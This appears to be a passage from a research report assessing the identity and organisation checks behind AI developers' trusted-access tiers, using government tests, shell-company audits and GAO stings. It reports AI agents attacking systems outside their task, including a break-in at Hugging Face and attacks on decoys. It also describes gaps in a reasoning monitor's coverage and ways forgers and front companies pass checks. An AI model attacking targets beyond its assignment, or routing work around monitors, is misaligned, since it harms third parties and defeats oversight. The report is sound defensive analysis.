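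Tests of the public version can also make a looser tier look safer than it is. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards in place, and received feedback about which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is good evidence that the public safeguards are strong, but members of a looser tier no longer face those safeguards in full.

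Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters and keeps the refusal training, so OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks against the model alone is closer to what an impostor in that tier would face. Astra refused 91.5% of these cyber attacks. GPT-6 Sol, which Blue members can use with reduced refusals, refused 79.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the first model in the tier, refused 59%. OpenAI wrote the test to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol would do better against ordinary requests, but an impostor who tried several of these attacks on it would probably have got through.

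Some testers use a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI has trained not to refuse. Testing it shows the most a model could do for an attacker. Members of a trusted-access tier still face some refusals, so their version falls between the helpful-only and public versions. A risk assessment of the tier should ideally test exactly what members receive. Anthropic came close when it ran staged attacks on Claude Opus 5.5 under the safeguards of different tiers.

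That test and OpenAI's comparison both measure the extra capability users get once approved. To estimate the extra risk, a developer also needs to know how likely it is to approve the wrong person and how likely monitoring is to stop that person in time.

OpenAI has since tested protections on the more permissive models too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the industrial security company Dragos used cyber-permissive Daybreak Red models in a controlled laboratory. Their requests progressed from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and giving devices unauthorised commands. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added or strengthened safeguards that include protection against stolen credentials. OpenAI rates the model Critical, as it does Astra. It scored 48.5% on a test of building exploits for known flaws,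 compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A stolen GPT-6 Cyber login is therefore more useful to an attacker than a GPT-5.6-Cyber login.

### Biology depends more on friction

In biology, the threat at OpenAI's High level is a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and the threat at its Critical level is an expert trying to make a new one. The company's threat models cover lone individuals, groups, state programs and insiders.

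OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several steps. It is less concerned about one dangerous answer getting past its filters than about steady access. In its general products, it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow such an attacker. Bans should therefore be more effective against this threat than against a quick cyberattack, though OpenAI does not estimate how soon a banned user could return.

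Trusted Access for Biology Research gives vetted organisations higher-risk answers, and OpenAI says it pairs this wider access with stronger checks on the institution, a review of the intended use, and monitoring. Those checks are weakest against two of the threats OpenAI lists, insiders and state programs, because both can work from a genuine institution.

The tests give some idea of how much the programs unlock. OpenAI asked Astra to find mistakes in laboratory procedures that experts had written from their own experience. It scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. The top fifth of the human experts scored 36.4% or more. If the adjustment leaves out refused questions, as SecureBio's does, Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. An approved biologist who met fewer refusals could therefore expect a result closer to 63.5%.

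SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards with the BioTIER questions. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. It still answered some requests it should have refused, though SecureBio had found that such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol varied in risk. A stricter public version gives more biologists with harmless requests a reason to apply for trusted access, so OpenAI has more institutions to check.

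OpenAI relies most heavily on vetting for the GPT-Rosalind models, where trusted access is the primary safeguard. The missing error rate for identity checks matters much more for these models than for Astra, whose public filters would still stop many requests if the checks failed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Cyber, the newer models available only to approved customers.

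### An honest user and a model that leaves its task

OpenAI also prepares for attacks that no user asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Identity checks could not have prevented this, because the problem was the models' behaviour.

Looser filters can make a model more likely to attack targets outside its task, because a filter that blocks an attacker's request may also stop the model's own attack. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber filters off, sometimes attacked such targets in a simulation.

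OpenAI's own tests gave better results. It placed decoy systems near some of the hardest exploit tasks and watched whether the model attacked them instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks and conditions differed. OpenAI later added a note to its alignment results that a lack of failures in testing does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

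OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber left a similar decoy alone in 99.93% of tests. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* gives 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400. This makes the model safer when an honest tester uses it, but it doesn't protect against an impostor, who chooses the target.

OpenAI added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it detects signs of unauthorised behaviour. The monitor runs while the model is working, so some harm can happen before it stops the conversation. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces. In another interface, when a customer's software sends each request separately, OpenAI cannot connect the requests or automatically pause the work. A company might therefore pass the vetting and protect its accounts, yet still send much of its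 traffic in a form that the monitor can't follow from beginning to end.

### Evidence that OpenAI may have but has not published

OpenAI may have tested its identity checks and described the results in its internal Safeguards Report, since the public cards leave out information that could help attackers. A high pass rate for fake applicants, for example, would encourage attackers. OpenAI could instead publish a less revealing figure, such as the number of attempts its testers made and whether the result met a target set in advance. Until it publishes something, readers outside the company have no evidence to justify giving the checks much credit.

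In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models while people use them, such as monitoring requests or blocking certain users. When the academic literature does not describe how a mechanism performs against an adversary, he rates it as though one were trying to defeat it. He considers whether a company already uses a mechanism separately from whether it withstands attack. For 15 of the 20, a major provider already used the basic technology, but he concludes that this readiness holds only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. Most of the ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

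OpenAI's cards answer Ansari's first question for identity checks, since they describe programs already running. For the second, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues describes a test in which a separate team tries to get past the customer checks. The result is used to estimate how long a ban delays an attacker. OpenAI already publishes similar information about jailbreak testing, including the hours spent and the number of jailbreaks that succeeded. It could report tests of its identity checks the same way, even if the law limited what the testers could do.

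Ansari also points to a problem that a test of individual applicants would miss. Customer checks on companies that train models usually cover a few large, identifiable customers running long computing jobs. Companies that use models through an API send many small requests, often written by software, and OpenAI can verify the company without knowing the person behind each request. It lets API customers attach a safety identifier that marks which of their users sent a request, so that it can act against that user alone. OpenAI describes the identifier as something customers can include. If they leave it out, OpenAI's response to one dishonest user may affect the whole company's account.

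## Tests of remote identity checks on individuals

OpenAI's system cards give no error rates for its identity checks, but the US government has tested similar technology. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested software that examines documents, matches faces and checks that a live person is present. The General Services Administration (GSA) tested complete products. The best face-matching software was very accurate, but most document checkers let through more forgeries than DHS considered acceptable. Even the best complete product rejected about one honest person in ten.

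### From photo to decision

An applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. The software first extracts the name, date of birth, document number and portrait from the document. A bad picture can cause errors in every later step. In an early DHS test, many systems had trouble when the portrait was rotated, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

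Next, the software judges whether the document is genuine. An examiner who holds the card can check raised print, the material, and inks that react to ultraviolet light. A phone picture shows little of this, so software looks for indirect signs, such as the interference pattern from photographing a screen. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged documents, lists blur, uneven light and image compression as weaknesses of phone pictures. Reading a document's chip gives stronger evidence, because software can check the chip's data cryptographically. However, the survey describes chip reading as unsuitable for many remote checks, partly because it requires special readers. No inspection can correct a mistake by the issuing office, such as giving a genuine card to someone with false papers.

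The software then compares the selfie with the portrait, calculates a similarity score, and accepts the applicant if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more honest people. This step can miss a lookalike, and it cannot detect a forged document that carries the forger's own photo.

A liveness check looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Active checks ask the person to do something, such as blink or move their head, while passive checks analyse pictures that the software already has. Neither type detects whether somebody else is directing the applicant.

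The service can compare the applicant's details with outside records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires services that follow its guidelines to confirm that the person the applicant claims to be has not died. It also recommends checking whether the phone number has recently moved to another device and how long the applicant's phone or email account has existed. These lookups can expose an invented identity, but they may miss a stolen one because its records are real.

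### Three ways the wrong person gets in

Each step protects against some kinds of deception and does nothing about others.

| Failure | Example | What could catch it | Government tests that measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | A fake licence with the applicant's own photo | Document check, record lookup | DHS document tests |
| Real identity used by someone else | A stolen licence | Face match, liveness check | DHS face-match and liveness tests |
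| Real person acting for another | An honest ID check, after which the account goes to somebody else | None of the steps | None |

When a forged licence shows the forger's own face, the face match and the liveness check both work correctly and accept the applicant. Whether the forger gets in therefore depends almost entirely on the document check and any record lookup. In a public comment to NIST, Turbeville argued that the only effective defence against one person doing this many times is to compare each new face with those of earlier applicants.

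A search like this could also help an AI developer recognise someone it has banned, but the search would need a much stricter threshold than an ordinary face match. If a system wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, a search through 50,000 members would wrongly match each new applicant with about five of them. The developer would also have to keep face data on everyone it had checked.

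A real person acting for someone else, perhaps for money or under pressure, can pass a remote identity check because the document is genuine, the face matches and a live person is present. More accurate software would not help, because these results are already correct. Kurz illustrates the difference between identifying people and deciding whether to admit them with an imaginary society without deception, where border guards believe a traveller's account of who she is but may still refuse her entry. A developer can look for this failure only in how the applicant explains the work or how somebody uses the account after approval.

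### Forged documents

DHS first tested 12 document-checking systems in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, using 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. Accuracy depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Arun Vemury, who directs DHS's biometric and identity technology center, called the error rates "quite large" in Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). Nextgov reported that DHS withheld detailed results to avoid helping criminals.

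DHS published more from its next round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted more fakes than DHS's threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met both thresholds. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes.

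One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document. A high rejection rate is therefore no evidence that a check keeps forgers out, though an applicant would probably think this system was very strict.

These rates depend on the quality of the fakes, which came through a DHS forensic laboratory, and on which documents the test included. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise*, a page by one of the vendors tested, describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Both accounts describe a test of American state IDs, but AI developers accept applicants from many countries. A system that does well on a Maryland driving licence may do worse on a passport or foreign identity card of a type it has rarely processed.

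### Stolen identities

Face matching was the strongest part of DHS's Remote Identity Validation Rally. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all of DHS's thresholds, and five met a stricter set of goals. But three vendors' systems failed more than half the time to match honest people with their own documents.

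According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor and the document's owner belonged to similar demographic groups. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate for such pairs at an acceptable level. The earlier demonstration had found a tenfold difference. The rate for similar pairs is the better guide to real impostors, since someone using another person's document probably did not choose it at random. But Shufti, one of the five vendors that met every goal, reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by similar impostors, or one in 5,000.

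The results for liveness checks were mixed. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes tests of six active and 12 passive systems. Only one passive system, from Paravision, met the threshold for stopping attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of honest users. In the earlier demonstration, the median system missed 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but the worst missed 88%.

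NIST tested 82 passive liveness algorithms in 2023, and Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reported better results when several were combined. However, if an applicant has to pass every algorithm in the combination, each one added is another chance to reject an honest person.

Together, these results suggest that it is harder to pass with a stolen document than with a forged one. Good face matching and liveness software would let through at most a few in every hundred people using stolen documents, while several document checkers accepted more than one in ten fakes. A developer that can improve only one step should probably choose the document check.

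### Synthetic faces and generated documents

Generative AI can produce faces of people who do not exist, imitate real people on video, and create pictures of documents. The DHS liveness figures cover presentation attacks, in which someone puts a false face in front of the camera. In an injection attack, false video replaces the camera's stream, so a system that recognises every mask and printout may still accept it. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to how well these systems detect injected deepfakes.

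Vendors in this area dispute each other's claims, and all of them have a commercial interest. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, argues that most products can detect basic presentation attacks but very few can detect a replaced video stream. An independent test of that claim would be useful. Biometric Update's report on the document rally does not include a separate error rate for AI-generated documents.

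NIST tests one kind of altered photo, the morph, which blends two people's faces so that both may match the same document. A morph is especially hard to detect on a genuine document, because checking the document for forgery reveals nothing. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing evaluation with results updated in January 2026, measures how many morphs each algorithm misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary photos. The false-alarm rate is set low because almost all applicants submit ordinary photos.

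Identity checks in live use can also be weaker than laboratory results suggest. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, surveyed age checks on 154 adult websites in four European countries and found most methods, including document-plus-selfie checks, largely ineffective. However, such sites have less reason to be strict than an AI developer does.

### How often honest people fail

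The GSA study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to what a real applicant experiences. In it, 3,991 people across the United States photographed their IDs and themselves on their own phones. Each person went through five commercial products in random order and did not learn whether they had passed. The researchers occasionally inserted known fraudulent attempts so that a vendor could not do well by tuning its product to accept everyone.

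The best of the five products GSA tested rejected 10.5% of honest participants, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. The worked example in the theory section assumed that 95% of honest applicants pass, which left 500 people wrongly rejected. At the best product's rate, that number would be about 1,050. The true rates may be higher, because the study left out people who gave up partway through. It also excluded fraudulent attempts from the results, so it does not show how well any of the products keeps impostors out.

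DHS got a much worse result when it looked at combinations of components. SAIC, a government contractor whose laboratory works on the DHS tests, reports in *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) that the median of 3,024 combinations accepted only 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC. Vemury told Nextgov that 5% of combinations accepted genuine users at least 90% of the time.

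Errors accumulate because an honest person has to pass every step. If three steps each accept 95% of honest people independently, only 86% pass all three. But the 46% figure probably overstates the problem for a careful buyer, because a very poor component worsens every combination that contains it, and a buyer can avoid that component. The GSA products, which vendors had assembled and sold, had a median acceptance rate of about 85%.

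Ordinary conditions such as bad lighting can make liveness checks reject many more honest people. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine passive liveness systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of honest people. In office light, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. When an app took the picture without help from staff, four did. In low light, only one did. Another system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung.

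Eight of these nine systems were already in commercial use, and all the vendors claimed that their products detected highly sophisticated attacks. The study measured only errors on honest people, so it did not test that claim. It showed that error rates in use can be far from a vendor's own target.

### Who fails more often

In the GSA study, one product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. For the best product, no group's error rate differed significantly from the average.

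The study's test would not have detected some differences between groups, though. For the best product, any group with an error rate between 6% and 15% counted as equitable. The range was this wide because smaller samples leave more room for chance, and only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the law of age estimation, NIST does not allow any group's error rate in biometric matching to be more than 25% higher than the rate for everyone. For the best GSA product, that limit would be about 13%, so a group with a 14% error rate would have exceeded it but still passed the study's test. However, NIST's rule concerns face matching, while the GSA rate also includes document errors.

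Active liveness checks in the earlier DHS demonstration failed 20% of people over 45, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. Passive checks were quicker, and the median passive system made no errors on honest users. A developer could therefore make its program easier for older researchers by choosing a good passive check. In DHS's later tests, at least one such system also stopped most attacks.

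### What a NIST level guarantees

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three identity assurance levels, each requiring stronger proof than the one below. Most US government identity proofing requires the middle level. The highest level requires the applicant to meet a trained agent in person.

For the middle level, *Position* gives a maximum false match rate of one in 10,000 for faces. It also reports that the European Union's border system allows one in 2,000 but must reject fewer than 1% of genuine travellers. The EU evidently accepts more risk from impostors to keep queues moving. For documents, Biometric Update reports that the NIST guidelines include DHS's recommendation to choose systems with error rates below 10%.

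Accepting 10% of fake documents would be a loose standard for a trusted-access tier. In the earlier calculation for GPT-6 Astra, admitting 2.6% of attackers roughly doubled the number of exploit demonstrations they could complete. If every attacker sent a fake document, a 10% acceptance rate would let in nearly four times as many, though a record lookup or a reviewer might stop some of them.

A level also describes a process, and following it does not guarantee good results. SAIC argues that systems installed to meet compliance rules need independent testing before anyone can trust their performance. SAIC sells such testing, but DHS's results support the argument.

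### What carries over to AI programs

The government results do not show how well Persona, the company that runs OpenAI's identity checks, performs. DHS and GSA published them without vendors' names, though some vendors have identified themselves. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six companies that GSA named as vendors for its study, and Persona is not among them.

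Knowing the vendor would not be enough to predict error rates, because the customer can often choose the match threshold. The same face matcher might reject 1% of honest applicants for one customer and 10% for another. In DHS's first face-matching test, testers had trouble setting a threshold that would produce a chosen false match rate on most systems. A developer would therefore need to measure errors at its own settings and among its own applicants.

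OpenAI also uses signals that the DHS component tests leave out, such as device health. A long-standing account with a consistent history is harder to fake than a document, so such signals may catch forgers who pass the photo check. They would be less useful against someone who buys or borrows an old account. Fatima and colleagues also suggest that checking documents against an authoritative source, such as driver-licensing records, would improve results.

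Biometric Update's account of OpenAI's check gives no thresholds or NIST assurance level, and OpenAI may not know the check's error rates. Vemury said that even verification companies often rely on their customers to tell them how much fraud gets through and how many honest people are blocked.

That feedback will probably be worse for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank often finds out about an impostor when money goes missing and the real customer complains. Someone who joins a trusted-access tier with a forged identity leaves no such victim to complain, and the people harmed later may never learn that an AI model was involved. Honest applicants who fail are also hard to count, because some give up and, as Vemury pointed out, a rejected honest person is easily mistaken for a caught fraudster. A test team like the one Clymer and colleagues propose could measure the real error rates if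 it applied with identities and documents that the developer already knew.

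## Tests of organisation checks with fictitious customers

The higher tiers of the AI programs admit only organisations, so an attacker needs either an accomplice inside a real company or a front company that exists mainly to pass the check. The direct way to measure how often a front would succeed is to invent one and apply, but OpenAI's system cards report no such test. The closest experiments come from other fields, where researchers and government auditors approached agents who set up companies, the US regulator of radioactive materials, and firms that make DNA to order.

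### Asking for a company without showing ID

People often buy shell organisations from corporate service providers, businesses that file the paperwork and sometimes supply an office address or a stand-in director. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects governments to be able to trace every company to its beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls it. Governments can usually do this only if the provider asked the customer for identification.

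Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification. They invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails in their names to 3,773 providers around the world, mostly in 2010 and 2011. Each email gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and most asked which identity documents the provider needed. Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and 22% asked for no documents at all.

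Most emails got no answer. If silence counts as a refusal, about 8.7% of the emails led to an offer of an untraceable company. A dishonest customer needs only one offer. If each email has an independent 8.7% chance of success, ten emails would produce at least one offer 60% of the time, and 25 emails would do so 90% of the time. Most of the providers that had ignored the researchers also ignored a harmless question sent later, so their silence was rarely a judgement about risk.

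The researchers also randomly varied the customer's profile. In the international sample, 8.7% of emails from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption led to an offer that required no ID. The rate was almost the same, 8.9%, when the consultant came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. It fell only to 5.4% when he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.

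When fictitious customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality, demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% of emails to 14.2%, and the researchers concluded that money encouraged providers to break the rules. The same table shows that offers without any ID also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, so the extra payment did not make an untraceable company easier to get.

Providers in tax havens followed the rules better than those in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 offshore providers to find one that asked for no ID, but only about 10 in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed study of 1,639 firms by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reported the same pattern. An AI developer that treated an American or British registration as safer than one from a small island would have been contradicting the evidence, at least at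 that time.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, so some providers had become more careful. The researchers put little weight on these differences, because the second list of providers came from a more thorough search and the industry had changed, but they conclude that ten years of stricter rules brought no visible improvement.

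Both rounds counted offers, and a provider that made one might still have asked for identification before completing the sale. The experiments show how easily someone could get a company that hides its owner, but not whether that company would pass an AI developer's review. Anthropic asks for photo ID from the person who applies, so a hidden owner would need a real person to act as the applicant.

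### What a company register proves

A registration number proves that someone filed the required papers and paid the fee. According to Findley and colleagues, registering can take a few hours or days and cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. A search of the register also confirms the company's name and usually its age, but not whether it has staff, customers or a purpose. Most shell organisations are legal and harmless. Some only hold shares in other companies, for example, so being a shell does not prove that an applicant has bad intent.

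Company registers mainly store records. When Findley and colleagues wrote their first report, they knew of only one register, Jersey's, that recorded beneficial owners. The others might list a legal owner who was only a stand-in. In one of their examples, authorities in Bangkok found North Korean weapons on a plane in 2009 and traced the lease to a New Zealand shell company, but found no information on who controlled the company.

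Britain and the European Union have since promoted public registers of beneficial owners. These give a reviewer a name to investigate and could reveal that an applicant shares an owner with a company the developer has already banned. But owners supply the names themselves, and the 2022 paper found that the registers required no proof. One entry in the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A reviewer would spot that entry at once but would probably miss an ordinary person who had agreed to be listed in the real owner's place.

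The Corporate Transparency Act created a US federal register of company owners, open to government agencies and, with a customer's consent, to banks. In March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. AI developers could not search the register freely even before the change, and most American applicants no longer have to appear in it.

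A developer can instead ask applicants who owns them, but Anthropic does not list ownership among the details an organisation should have ready. Kurz explains that the Legal Entity Identifier, a global number for organisations, comes with verified reference data, and that a newer version can also confirm that a person holds a particular office. Neither version shows how reliably anyone has identified the people who control the organisation.

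Written rules are also a poor guide to how well gatekeepers apply them. The 2022 paper compared the strictness of countries' laws in 2010 with what their providers did in the experiment, and found that differences in the law accounted for only 17% of the differences in behaviour. FATF's president complained that most supervisors and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach". A long list of required documents is therefore weak evidence that a program admits few fronts, because that also depends on what its reviewers do with the documents.

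### Undercover applications for radioactive materials

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most state governments license companies that use radioactive materials, for example in medical devices and industrial gauges. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested this system with invented companies three times. These tests most closely resemble applying for a trusted-access tier, because an official has to decide whether an unknown organisation is real and has a legitimate use for something dangerous.

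In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a bogus company within four weeks, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). The environmental organisation Bellona (2007) reported that NRC officials did little background checking, held no face-to-face interview and did not visit the company. The undercover investigators then altered the licence and got suppliers to agree to sell them a dangerous quantity of radioactive material.

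The NRC responded by telling its own staff and state regulators to visit unknown applicants before granting a licence. GAO tested the visits with three new companies. Its *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that investigators leased an empty space for each company and did not try to make it look like a business. Regulators refused two of the applications because of what they learned on the visits. The investigators admitted that some questions were hard to answer "because of the fictitious nature of our business," according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

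In the third case the official saw the empty site but accepted a promise that the company would build facilities and hire staff after it got the licence. An AI developer faces the same temptation to accept promises from a start-up, which may have a good reason for having little to show. The developer could give such a company a lower tier until a reviewer can confirm that it has staff and customers.

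Two refusals in three applications are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so the test is too small to measure how well the visits work. The fictitious applicants were also easier to catch than a patient attacker, who could have furnished the office and prepared for the questions. Still, the visits clearly made the fraud harder, since the 2007 investigators got their licence without one.

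In the most recent test, GAO bypassed the regulator. Its shell companies gave two suppliers a forged licence, and both shipped radioactive material, which investigators refused on delivery and sent back. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the rules allowed suppliers to rely on the customer's copy of the licence for this quantity. For larger quantities, suppliers had to confirm the licence with the regulator or through its verification system. Together, the two purchases might have added up to a quantity that needed the stricter check, but each supplier saw only its own order.

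NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that GAO had set up five shell companies with websites but no premises. GAO tried to place a third order, which failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake. A careful supplier could therefore catch the forgery, but the rules did not require suppliers to check that carefully.

GAO recommended that suppliers always confirm a licence with the authority that issued it. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners could not agree on a rule that would have required this, and according to GAO they had taken no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on licences with built-in security features. The lesson for an AI developer is to get confirmation from the issuer, because applicants can forge or alter the documents they supply. Anthropic prefers evidence in public records, which is consistent with this, but it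 accepts an uploaded document when no public link exists. The reviewer must then rely on that document, as the suppliers in GAO's tests did, unless someone contacts the issuer.

### DNA orders

In October 2023, with FBI approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies that make DNA. Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reports that 36 of the companies shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group whose members voluntarily screen orders. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

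The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) quotes the researchers as saying that nearly all of the industry's screening "failed to reject lightly disguised orders". This is weaker evidence about customer checks than the GAO tests, because the orders were designed to test whether companies would recognise what they were making. A company that saw nothing suspicious in the sequence had little reason to question the customer.

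In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) blame US law, which controls complete sequences that can produce a dangerous pathogen but not fragments of them. The companies therefore had no legal duty to restrict these orders. Esvelt told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024) that thousands of skilled people can now make infectious viruses from synthetic DNA that is on sale. A supplier therefore can't assume that assembly is too difficult for a malicious customer.

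The experiment also shows that a gatekeeper can act reasonably and still fail because it has incomplete information. An attacker could similarly split work between two AI developers, each of which would see a plausible customer with a modest request. Neither could connect the requests unless they shared information.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research group, planned a test in 2024 and 2025 that would separate customer screening from sequence screening. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes sending DNA companies orders from customers with different attributes, for sequences of varying risk. If a suspicious customer and a trustworthy one ordered the same sequence, any difference in the response would come from the customer check. AI developers could learn more from such a result than from the influenza test.

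### How hard each proof is to fake

The table compares the kinds of evidence that Anthropic accepts from organisations. Apart from the price and speed of registering a company, the effort ratings are judgements, because none of the experiments priced the other kinds of evidence. These judgements are based on how much real work the evidence normally represents and who keeps the record.

| Proof | What it establishes | Effort for a front | Can a reviewer check it independently? |
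|---|---|---|---|
| Registration number | The company exists on paper | Low; the entry can be genuine | Yes, in the register |
| Company email domain | The applicant controls the domain | Low for a new domain, higher for a real firm's domain | Yes, but only control of the domain |
| One year since registration | The company is not brand new | Little money, but early planning | Yes, in the register |
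| Redacted contract, test report or client reference | The firm appears to have had work | Low if an accomplice vouches for it | Only by reaching a client whose existence the reviewer can confirm |
| Public credit for a vulnerability | The firm has reported a real flaw | Moderate; needs skill | Yes, in the public record |
| Staff security certificates | Particular people passed an exam | Moderate to high; needs qualified people | Yes, if the issuer confirms them |
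| Security audit certificate or report | An auditor examined the firm's controls | High if genuine, lower if forged | Yes, if the issuer or auditor confirms it |
| Testing accreditation | An outside body assessed the firm | High | Yes, in the accrediting body's directory |

Registration is the easiest proof to check and one of the easiest to obtain. Confirming the registration number rules out a carelessly invented company but not a front company. Checking the email domain has the same weakness, since GAO's shell companies also had websites. It does help when an outsider claims to work for a well-known company, because the outsider would need access to that company's domain.

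Spending money cannot make a new company meet a minimum age requirement sooner, but someone who buys an older company inherits its age. A reviewer should therefore check whether the company's ownership or business changed recently.

Client references are the weakest item on the list relative to how convincing they look. Redaction is normal in security testing because clients do not want strangers to read about their weaknesses, but it also removes the details a reviewer would need to check. Calling the client helps only if the reviewer finds the number through an independent source and the client is not a front.

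Certificates and vulnerability credits are harder to fake because they require skill, which a capable attacker also has. These proofs keep out people with no background in security, but are weak evidence of what a qualified person wants to do. Credits are probably also becoming easier to earn, since AI models now find many software flaws. Anthropic nevertheless lets a testing firm offer a single recent credit as its only outside credential.

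Accreditation is a stronger check because an outside body has examined the organisation and can later withdraw its approval, but that body did not vet the firm for access to a dangerous AI model. A genuine, accredited firm can still employ a dishonest tester or be owned by people who answer to a hostile government.

A check that accepts any one item from a list is only as strong as the item that is easiest to provide. If the applicant must provide all of them, a front has to satisfy every requirement and keep the names, dates and people consistent. A reviewer can then ask how the items connect, for example which of the certified testers worked on the contract. GAO's investigators had trouble at this point, when regulators asked questions about their fictitious business.

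### How many fictitious applicants a test would need

An AI developer could run the missing experiment, but it would need many more applications than GAO's three to show that a check is good. Suppose the limit is the 2.6% admission rate from the earlier calculation for GPT-6 Astra. To show with 95% confidence that its check admits a smaller share of fronts, the developer would have to refuse about 114 fictitious applicants in a row. If one got through, it would need more applications.

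A small test could still expose a bad check, for example if a program admitted five of the first ten fictitious customers. The developer could also copy the design of *Global Shell Games* and vary one feature at random, such as the age of the company or the presence of a client reference, to find out which features change its reviewers' decisions.

The reviewers should not know which applications are fake, or they will check them more carefully than usual. But creating more than a hundred convincing companies would be expensive, and registering them under false names could break the law. The developer could instead add invented files to its reviewers' normal queue, but reviewers who looked up the companies in public registers would find nothing. To test that step fairly, the developer would need help from the registries and accrediting bodies, or real, inactive companies whose owners had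 agreed to take part.

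## Sold, shared and stolen accounts

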